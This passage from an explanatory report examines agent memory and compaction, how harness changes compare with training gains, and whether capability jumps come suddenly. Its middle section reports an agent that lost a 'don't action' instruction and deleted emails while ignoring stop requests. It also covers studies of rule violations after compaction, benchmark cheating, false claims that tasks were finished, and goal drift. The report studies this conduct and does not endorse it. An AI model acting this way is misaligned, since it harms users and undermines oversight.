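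OpenAI's own tests showed bigger improvements over GPT-5.1-Codex, including a rise from 66.3% to 79.9% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. But the new model ran at a higher reasoning effort and differed in other ways, so this gain can't be credited to compaction alone.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is now several generations old. A month after its release, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported further improvements from compaction. By September 2026, OpenAI was replacing repeated compaction for Astra with the notes and searchable context windows described earlier. According to *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the new mode also includes a new_context tool, which starts a fresh window that continues from the saved notes and history.

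### How reward reaches an old note

OpenAI's announcement gives no details of the training, but academic papers show how it can be done. The main difficulty is that a memory mistake has delayed effects. In the theatre project, the agent's summary at turn 88 leaves out the rule about whole cents. Nothing marks the summary as bad at that point, and the omission does no harm until the agent builds the refund page.

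Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, gets around this by comparing whole attempts. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, used it to train an agent that condenses finished work. A "branch" command starts a subtask, and a "return" command ends it and replaces the steps taken in the branch with a short message about the outcome. A branch resembles a subagent but starts with the main agent's context, which would include the theatre's ban on test emails.

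During training, the model tries each task eight times and gets a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Each token the model wrote then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in a failed attempt gets −0.58. A return message from early in the task therefore gets as much credit as the final answer from the same attempt.

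This method can also reward a poor message when an attempt succeeds by luck. Over many attempts, good messages should still receive more reward because they lead to success more often. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

Sun and colleagues found that this reward alone didn't teach folding well. The model filled the main thread with long searches, or finished a subtask and carried on working in the same branch. They added penalties for particular tokens:

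- Once the main thread takes up more than half of the context limit, its tokens get −1, except in turns that open a branch.
- If a branch goes beyond its subtask, as judged by the small model GPT-5 nano, its tokens get −0.2.
- Tokens in a failed tool call get −1.

The training program adds the penalty to the attempt's reward and keeps the result between 0 and 1. A penalty has no effect on a failed attempt, because the reward is already 0. In a successful attempt, a penalty of −1 lowers a token's advantage from +1.73 to −0.58, the same as if the attempt had failed, while a penalty of −0.2 lowers it to +1.27. The model can therefore learn from a successful attempt without also learning its wasteful habits.

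Summaries cause another problem for training. They determine what the model sees later, so as the model learns to write different summaries, the inputs to its later decisions keep changing. To address this, *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) computes separate training signals for summaries and actions. It also adds a term meant to make the model behave consistently whether it has a summarised history or the full one.

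### Learning from corrected attempts

A model can also learn memory operations from examples. In *Context as a Tool*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with complete, uncompressed records of an agent fixing software. They inserted an average of about four compression calls into each record, at points such as the end of a subtask or a change of strategy. They then trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate 20,000 of these edited records.

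They discarded failed attempts, but success was only weak evidence that the summaries were good. The original agent could see its full history throughout, so it could succeed even if the summary inserted later left out something vital. A separate filter removed records with obviously poor memory management, such as frequent compression that achieved little.

The agent in *ACM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) has one tool that summarises its history and saves the original messages in a file, and another that queries those messages. It decides when to use them. The researchers had a larger model correct a smaller one.

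The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task both with and without the memory tools. A much larger Qwen model then reviewed the attempts with access to the correct answer. In the attempts without tools, the larger model inserted memory operations where the small model was repeating itself or had gathered enough to summarise. In the attempts with tools, it replaced premature compression with a more useful step, such as another search or a final answer. The small model then continued from each correction.

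Finally, the small model learned to match a stronger model's next-token probabilities. The training covered everything the small model had written, including its searches and reasoning, so it could have taught the model more than memory management.

### How much training added to the same harness

The table separates the effect of each harness from the effect of training a model to use it. The first web search test is BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. The coding test is SWE-bench Verified. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

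| Method and test | Plain loop | New harness | New harness and memory training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Folding, web search | 28.6 | 42.0 | 62.0 |
| Context-Folding, coding | 43.6 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| ACM, web search | 57.0 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| ACM, live web search (DeepSearchQA) | 36.7 | 40.5 | 42.5 |
| ACM, coding | 48.9 | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| Context as a Tool, coding | 48.8 | 55.0 | 57.8 |

Context as a Tool has the cleanest comparison. The model in its first two columns had also trained on 20,000 coding examples, but without compression, so the last 2.8 points come from the memory examples rather than extra coding practice. That difference is 14 tasks out of 500, which could be chance. Training more clearly reduced token use, from an average of 5.07 million tokens per task to 2.75 million.

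Those runs allowed up to 500 steps. With a limit of 150 steps, the new harness scored 53.0% without memory training and the plain loop scored 53.2%, so the harness made a difference only when the agent could work for longer.

Training helped most on BrowseComp-Plus, adding 20 points for Context-Folding and 9.2 for ACM. Both groups trained on 680 of its questions and tested on another 150, so the tests involved the same kind of search over the same documents as the training. Li and colleagues used DeepSearchQA only for testing, and training added 2 points there. At least part of what the model learned on BrowseComp-Plus may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

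Sun and colleagues also trained the plain loop, which helps explain the folding agent's 20-point gain. Both harnesses had a window of about 32,000 tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the plain loop from 28.6% to 44.6% and the folding agent from 42.0% to 56.7%. The folding agent led by 13.4 points before this training and 12.1 after it, so ordinary training made the model better at the task without increasing the benefit of folding. The penalties aimed at folding added the remaining 5.3 points.

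Before training, the plain loop scored 47.8% with a 327,000-token window, about 6 points more than the folding agent. After each was trained in its own way, the folding agent led by 8 points.

### AutoMem's two loops

In *AUTOMEM*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first improved the harness, then trained the model, and measured the gain from each step separately. Their agent keeps notes in files as it plays three games: Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements; MiniHack, a set of eight short puzzles and quests; and NetHack, the full dungeon game described earlier. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

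In the first loop, Claude Opus 4.6 reads complete records of games, looks for memory failures and rewrites the harness. In NetHack, the agent's map file had filled up with repeated entries for the same places. Claude added a command that keeps one entry per coordinate and overwrites it when the agent sees the place again. The program keeps a new version of the harness only if it raises the average score.

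The second loop trains the model to use memory. Claude Opus 4.7 reads records of many more games, selects examples of good memory decisions that the 32B model made, and chooses the training settings. The training adds a small set of weights to a copy of the 32B model. This copy handles most memory operations, while the original model chooses the moves.

The scores are percentages of progress through each game, with standard errors:

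| Agent | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model with its first memory files | 25.0 ± 5.5 | 7.5 ± 4.2 | 0.42 ± 0.37 |
| After harness revisions | 47.3 ± 2.1 | 27.5 ± 7.1 | 1.57 ± 0.35 |
| After memory training as well | 51.4 ± 3.8 | 30.0 ± 7.3 | 1.85 ± 0.44 |
| 72B model in the standard harness | 27.3 ± 3.6 | 5.0 ± 3.4 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |

The harness revisions added 22.3, 20.0 and 1.15 points, and training added 4.1, 2.5 and 0.28. Training accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of the total gain in each game. Its effect is also hard to distinguish from chance; on MiniHack, for example, 2.5 points is one extra success in 40 games.

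The change in behaviour is better evidence that training had an effect. The model learned to check what its files already contained before adding to them. In NetHack, the untrained model wrote to its files 4.66 times for every search when recording events. After training, the ratio fell to 1.31, and it also fell by more than half in the other two games.

The first loop resembles the one *The Agency Overhang* warned about, in which a model improves its own harness. But here a strong model improved a much weaker model's harness, and the gains levelled off after two to five revisions.

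### Does memory matter more than scale?

The comparison with the 72B model shows that a smaller model with a harness fitted to the game can beat a larger one without it. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that well-managed memory matters more than model scale on these tasks, but to test that, they would also need to run the 72B model in the revised harness.

The increase from 32 to 72 billion parameters is also modest, and both models come from an old generation. In the standard harness, Gemini 3 Pro scored 57.3% on Crafter, 40.0% on MiniHack and 6.8% on NetHack, higher than the fully improved 32B agent on all three. The margins of error are wide, and Gemini differs in more than size, but a better model without the special harness did at least as well.

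Many of the revisions also went beyond memory. For Crafter, Claude supplied the rules for making tools and later had the harness block impossible actions. For MiniHack, the harness directed the agent towards the goal once the goal was in view. For NetHack, where the score depends partly on how deep the agent gets, the harness directed it down any staircase it reached. Some of the improvement therefore came from a stronger model's advice about how to play.

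The way Wu and colleagues chose the revisions probably inflates the scores too. They kept a revision if it improved results on the fixed set of games they also used for the final scores. NetHack had only five of these games, so a lucky run could make a revision look useful.

The games were also a favourable test for memory, because the agent can't see the whole world at once and has to keep track of places, supplies and dangers. Each game needed its own harness and its own trained memory model, and the files started empty in every new game. These results don't show that memory would matter more than scale in a research project, where the agent may have all the relevant facts and still misunderstand them.

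### Cases the division can and cannot sort

Gains from infrastructure are easy to distinguish from gains from training when a developer changes the harness but not the model's weights. AutoMem's first loop and the searchable log that raised GPT-5.5's score on ARC-AGI-3 are examples. Since the weights stayed the same, the gain comes from the harness, even if the model needed certain skills to benefit from it.

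Gains from software are harder to separate from gains from training when the model has trained in the harness. If a developer turns on compaction for a model trained to use it, only the software changes that day, but the gain may depend on training from months earlier. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning, so the same could apply to them. A developer might also train a model for a memory feature before releasing it. Outsiders would then see a sudden gain that seemed to come from software alone, although the developer had trained the model for it.

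Testing the old and new weights in both the old and new harnesses would show how much the gain depends on pairing the new weights with the new harness. Sun and colleagues nearly did this, but they trained one set of weights for the plain loop and another for folding. Running the folding model in the plain loop would show how much of its new skill remains without the folding harness.

The split between model and harness can also change over time, because a model can learn a skill that software first supplied. AutoMem's revised harness encouraged the agent to check its notes before writing, and training then strengthened the habit in the weights. If someone later removed the instruction and the score stayed the same, the harness would seem to contribute nothing, even though the training examples came from an agent using it. Chen and colleagues list this split among the field's most important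 open measurement problems. It is hard to measure partly because a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

A trained memory manager is harder still to classify. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a separate model that edits an agent's context while the agent's own weights stay fixed. Before training, the manager made agents do worse on average than a plain loop. After training, it raised the scores of four agents on BrowseComp-Plus by an average of 39% and nearly doubled Kimi's score. For the agent, this is an infrastructure change, but it depends on new weights in another model. Once the manager is trained, a developer could add it to a compatible agent as quickly as any other software.

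Training a new model takes months, which leaves time for safety tests, but training an existing model to use memory can take much less time. Sun and colleagues used 50 training steps, and Wu and colleagues trained each memory model on two GPUs using 444 to 1,597 examples. Anyone who can download a model's weights could do something similar without telling its developer or the people who tested it.

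## What memory does to goals, constraints and errors

Most tests of memory systems score whether the agent finished its task. But a handover can preserve the work and the goal while losing the limits the user set, so the theatre's agent could build a working website and still send test emails to real customers. A handover can also pass on a mistake as if it were a fact.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

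In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an agent in OpenClaw work on her email. According to her account, quoted by Willison, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost the instruction at that point. It began deleting old emails. She told it to stop three times in three minutes, but it kept going, and she had to shut it down from the computer it ran on.

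TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete them. Yue herself diagnosed compaction as the cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she adds that she had removed the standing instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but may have missed some. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages. One of its commands included a comment about looping until everything old was gone, so it may not have read them until the loop ended.

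In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox, a similar instruction and a compaction prompt chosen to match the incident. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

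The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it. Losing the instruction therefore made a deletion much more likely, though most agents that lost it still deleted nothing. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so a model can still break a rule that is in its context. The sessions came from only 20 random seeds, with five versions of the scripted message for each, so the exact rates are less certain than 100 sessions would suggest.

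### How often rules survive

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar comparison on seven models. The agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then does routine work, then gets a request that would break the rule. With the rule in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never seen the rule. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summary by hand. The model broke rules in 60% of runs when the summary left them out and in none when Chen put them back.

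How often a model broke a rule depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. In tests of five company rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 93% of runs with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM-5.1's. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's.

Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not revealing personal data. Models have learned those norms in training, so they don't need a note to follow them.

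In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied larger models on jobs with many compactions. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't see. Three rules forbid it to copy the program, use the internet or submit anything but an original implementation. Although the compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.9. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

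If every compaction removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first one did, 2.9 of the three rules would be missing by the tenth. The actual loss is smaller, probably because the result combines models that lose nearly all the rules early with models that keep most of them for a long time.

Losing the rules had little effect on scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules can't have caused them to start. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the rules to be lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it into its summary.

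In 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, the next summary kept 81% of the instructions people gave. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

The studies give very different rates:

| Study and material | Rules lost in one compaction |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, rules inserted into long histories | 83% |
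| Wang and colleagues, rules from real software projects | at least 71% |
| Chen, summaries of at most 15 words | 77% |
| Chen, summaries of at most 300 words | 12% |
| Salle and colleagues, rules against cheating | 31% |
| Salle and colleagues, all instructions in real sessions | 19% |

Wang and colleagues mostly used small models, and their average includes two methods that write no summary and kept almost no rules. Some of their histories joined over a hundred separate chats, where one early rule is easy to overlook. The real sessions, by contrast, include many instructions about the product, which an agent can often recover from the code it wrote. The 37% is therefore more relevant than the 19% to someone who tells an agent not to touch a folder.

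A harness can preserve most rules that people state explicitly, with little overhead. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rule into a separate list, which the harness added to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules. Chen reinserted the exact rule after compaction, which added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. Some harnesses already protect certain text this way, as Inspect does with the original request. But protecting the original request doesn't preserve limits that a user thinks of halfway through a job or considers too obvious to state.

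### When the record contains a mistake

A false entry in the record can do as much damage as a missing rule. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 calls this context poisoning. While the model was playing Pokémon, false information got into the part of its context that listed its goals, and the agent pursued aims that were impossible in the game. Every new call included the false goals again, so the notes that were meant to keep the agent on course kept it on the wrong one. (METR's runs showed a milder version, in which Opus 4.5 stuck to a poor plan.)

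Models may also make more mistakes because they can see their earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, it receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

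Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue an error-filled history with more errors. Larger models performed better when the history was long and correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

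Reasoning protects models less when the mistake concerns the problem they are working on. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. On competition mathematics, most open-weight reasoning models lost about 10 to 20 points. GPT-5 lost about 6 at most, and Gemini 3 Pro about 4. Even telling the open-weight models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports drops of 10% to 42% after one earlier mistake and 24% to 62% after five. The tendency therefore persists in later reasoning models, but it was much weaker in the strongest models in these tests.

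A record of past errors can also help. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76% of errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of a different type. They may have reused what worked the first time, though some types of error may just be easier to fix.

Removing the history helped in the running-total task, where the errors existed only in the text, but this doesn't show that a harness should always delete mistakes. Most agents also change things outside the context window, and deleting the record of an action doesn't undo it.

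Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents two-thirds of the way through a task and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In 319 cases, the earlier agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. The new agent got 66% of its next few entries right when given a note that pointed out the mistake and supplied the right value, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note of the same length. Editing the history to show that the earlier agent had entered the right value, while leaving the wrong one in the plan, lowered the share of correct entries from 50% to 44%.

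An agent can make the same false claim by accident when it writes a summary. In 393 of the 1,350 original runs, the agent declared the task finished although the plan still contained a wrong value it had entered. If the theatre's agent writes "seat bug fixed" when the bug is still there, it will have little reason to test the bug in the next session. A better note would describe the bug, the attempted repair and the result of the last test.

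### Keeping to an assigned goal

Summaries usually preserve the task itself, but an agent can stop pursuing a goal that is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this with a simulated investment fund in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave the agent a standing instruction either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then showed it news articles and emails that favoured the other goal without ordering it to switch. All four models drifted to some extent, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift in every model.

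*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably from the goal of maximising profit. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to the assigned goal, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the fund experiments. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares that GPT-4o mini had bought for the wrong goal.

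The standing instructions still contained the right goal when the new models took over. Opening every window with the original task, as the harnesses described earlier do, may therefore not be enough, because a record of contrary behaviour can outweigh the instruction. The result also suggests a risk in using a cheap model for part of a long job before a stronger one takes over. But all the continuations in the pressure test started from a single GPT-4o mini run, and the new models received its messages rather than a summary. A summary might carry over less of the pattern or turn the mistaken strategy into an explicit plan.

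### Herd's argument about learning

In these experiments, people created the pressure or altered the history. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) argues that an agent that starts out well aligned could also change through its own learning. Herd expects developers to give agents lasting memory because a worker who can't learn on the job is of limited use. The agent will then store conclusions it considers important, and some will affect how it applies its values.

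Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An agent trained to help people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people, and save this as a fact. It would then apply the same trained values differently. Herd thinks developers can't easily block such learning, because the agent acquires useful knowledge in the same way. He adds that reflecting on its values might also make an agent more consistent, which could be good or bad.

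One objection is that the vegetarian child may have cared about animals all along, in which case the child's values didn't change. This doesn't undermine Herd's claim, which is about what he calls functional alignment, meaning how the agent's values work out in practice. A stronger objection is that training still influences every call, so a saved belief competes with what the model learned earlier. Chen's results suggest that trained safety norms can hold up well when the context changes. But Chen removed rules from the context rather than adding new beliefs, so the experiment tests only part of Herd's argument.

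Memory can also correct behaviour. According to TechBriefly, Yue's agent admitted its mistake and saved a rule against making bulk changes to email without approval. This is the kind of learning Herd describes, and it helps here as long as the harness shows the agent the rule next time.

In 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, and he called the early signs of changing values in chatbots noisy. Models using Anthropic's memory tool or Codex now choose what to write to memory. Researchers could test his argument by letting an agent build up notes over many tasks, then giving it the same difficult choices with and without those notes.

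### Finishing tasks, keeping unintended goals and leaving a readable record

The evidence that memory helps agents finish long assigned tasks is strong, though it varies by model and task. Controlled experiments, such as those with the searchable log, directly support this benefit. Salle and colleagues report that GPT-5.4's scores did not fall even in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex did worse after about eight.

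The experiments described here only indirectly support the claim that memory lets an unintended goal persist. Menon and colleagues showed that a model given another model's history can continue in the same wrong direction, against the standing instructions. But emails and news kept pushing the agent in that direction, so this was not a goal that a model had formed by itself. Compaction might even erase such a goal if it exists only in the context, since summaries tend to leave out what the task doesn't require.

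An agent can also become more dangerous without any goal of its own. If compaction keeps the task but drops the limits on it, the agent will work as persistently as before without those limits, as Yue believes happened with her inbox.

Written memory helps people see what an agent is working from. In the inbox experiment, anyone who read the summaries could have found the 75 sessions that lacked the instruction, including 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. But Menon and colleagues found that agents often described the right goal while drifting from it, so a reviewer also has to compare the notes with the agent's actions.

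This kind of check requires readable text, which native compaction and retained reasoning may not provide. The developer can still use Chen's test for a known rule, by asking the agent after compaction to do something the rule forbids. An unintended goal is harder to test for because the developer doesn't know what to ask.

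## Whether past gains from infrastructure came suddenly

A gain in ability can be sudden in three ways. It can be a jump, which is a large gain from a single change. It can be a trend break, where ability starts to grow faster than before. Or it can be an untested gain, which arrives between one safety test and the next.

A large gain can go unmeasured even without a jump or a break in trend. Suppose a developer tests an agent every January, and each week's changes to the harness lengthen the tasks it can complete by 1.5%. After a year, the length has more than doubled (1.015^52 ≈ 2.17). No week brought a jump, and if the previous year went the same way, there was no trend break either, but the developer hasn't yet tested the agent with any of the year's changes.

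In several comparisons described earlier, scores jumped when the harness changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, nearly tripled. These comparisons show what a change of software can do on a particular test, but dated records are better evidence of how agents' abilities have changed over time.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which came out in the spring of 2023, were the first popular attempt to exploit an overhang with software. Both were free programs that put a memory, a task list and a loop around GPT-4. BabyAGI needed only three kinds of model call: one to carry out the next task, one to write new tasks based on the result, and one to put the list in order. It stored its results in a database that it could search by embedding. AutoGPT could also browse the web, write files and run code.

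*Scaffolded LLMs*, a blog post from that year, assumed for the sake of argument that such programs could lead to artificial general intelligence. It noted that anyone who knew English could start adjusting the prompts, and that the designs were still simple enough to suggest an overhang. But it predicted that the overhang would be released through a long line of versions by many people, each building on the last, rather than all at once by one inspired programmer. It also warned that correcting errors might take so many resources that progress would stall.

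The programs could take several steps on their own. The post repeats a claim that AutoGPT, when asked to find agents advertising tax avoidance schemes, went on to try to report them to the UK tax authority. But on long tasks, both programs tended to repeat themselves, invent pointless subtasks and run up a bill without finishing.

GPT-4 was probably the main reason. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the model could complete tasks that take a programmer about four minutes. A list of twenty such tasks is little help if the model gets half of them wrong, especially when the same model decides whether each one is finished.

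Later models supplied much of the missing reliability. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The software around the models has changed less. Carlini's compiler project of 2026 used a restart script, progress files and a simple way to claim tasks, all of which would have been familiar to BabyAGI's users.

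Context windows also grew, from about 8,000 tokens in the standard version of GPT-4 to hundreds of thousands, so agents now need memory software less often. BabyAGI's memory worked by retrieving similar text, a method that has since done badly in some tests. Running BabyAGI's original code with a 2026 model would show how much of the failure was due to the software.

### Gains expressed as training compute

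AutoGPT was one of many additions people tried. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared the gains from such additions by estimating how much more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without them. If a plain model needs five times as much training compute to match the improved one, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

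They surveyed techniques applied after a model's initial training. Most had a gain above 5 and some above 20. Four of them are closest to infrastructure:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tasks, less elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
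| Retrieval of similar text | over 43 on one dataset, less elsewhere | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| An agent harness called LATS | over 10 on small programming problems | none | about 80 |

If developers increase training compute fourfold each year, a gain of 5 is worth about 14 months of that growth, and a gain of 10 about 20 months. By this measure, a technique that takes a day to install could bring a jump in capability.

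But the gains apply to particular benchmarks, whereas more training tends to help with nearly everything. Retrieval's gain of 43, for example, is for predicting the next word of a text, which is a very different task from keeping to a plan. The agent harness also used about 80 times as much computing each time it ran, and part of its improvement came from that extra computing.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from existing papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. Many of those papers introduced the techniques they measured, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work. Some techniques help only once a model is large enough, which seems to have been true of the loops and task lists of 2023.

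### Better models in simple harnesses

METR's time horizons are the longest series in which the models changed a lot while the harness changed little. The table combines rounded figures from Lee, METR (2026), METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster's blog post.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
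| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the time horizon grew at least 16-fold in about 13 months. That is four doublings, a little over three months each.

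Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR ran most of the models in its original series in one general harness, with slight modifications for o1 and o1-preview. In January 2026 METR moved to Inspect and revised its tasks. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. If the new infrastructure had added much ability, the older models' time horizons should have risen substantially too.

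Under the shared conditions of the re-estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, reached 320. Better models are therefore the most likely source of most of this growth. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex supports this, since neither product clearly beat METR's own harnesses.

METR didn't test every model under identical conditions. It uses more than one simple harness and has raised its token budgets. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had allowed up to then, but found that the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. Newer models may also have learned during training to work in a loop with tools, and the series measures the effects of that training too.

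The series shows that agents' abilities can grow very quickly while the harness stays simple, but it doesn't show that memory software is unimportant for longer work.

### Signs of a trend break

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said growth might have sped up since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) found a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

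The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks more like a sudden gain. The time horizon went from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, whereas a doubling time of four months would have raised it to only 7.7 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports an earlier median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and in February a model had already reached half that.

But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes the 7.7 hours the trend predicts. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few failures to use in estimating the model's limit. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

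An earlier forecast makes chance a less satisfying explanation. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026 if their trend continued. It deliberately chose assumptions that gave a high figure, and the result was 13 hours 25 minutes. The early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed that in March. Ability somewhere in the industry could therefore exceed even a high six-month estimate, and the likely cause in this case was a new model. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since revised its tasks.

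### When the scale itself makes a jump

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked METR's scale using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian found this roughly true over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

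Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls within the flat stretch, so a small improvement in a model or a harness could have produced much of it. The measured data therefore show the same problem as the earlier recovery example, where a slight gain in ability greatly increased the length of the tasks an agent could complete.

Human completion times for the longest tasks are uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. Changing the suite can also change a model's score. The same GPT-5 model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to over 3 hours when the suite changed. METR says time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

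Some critics doubt that the tasks measure the right thing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. He also cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. The lack of penalties matters most for long-horizon coherence, because an agent that loses track of its work can often recover when mistakes have minor consequences.

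### Slower progress on real research

METR published its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people much longer, and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

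OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures from the company's own research. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success roughly tripled in those seven months. New models and new harnesses both arrived during that time, and two dates are too few to tell whether the gain came in steps.

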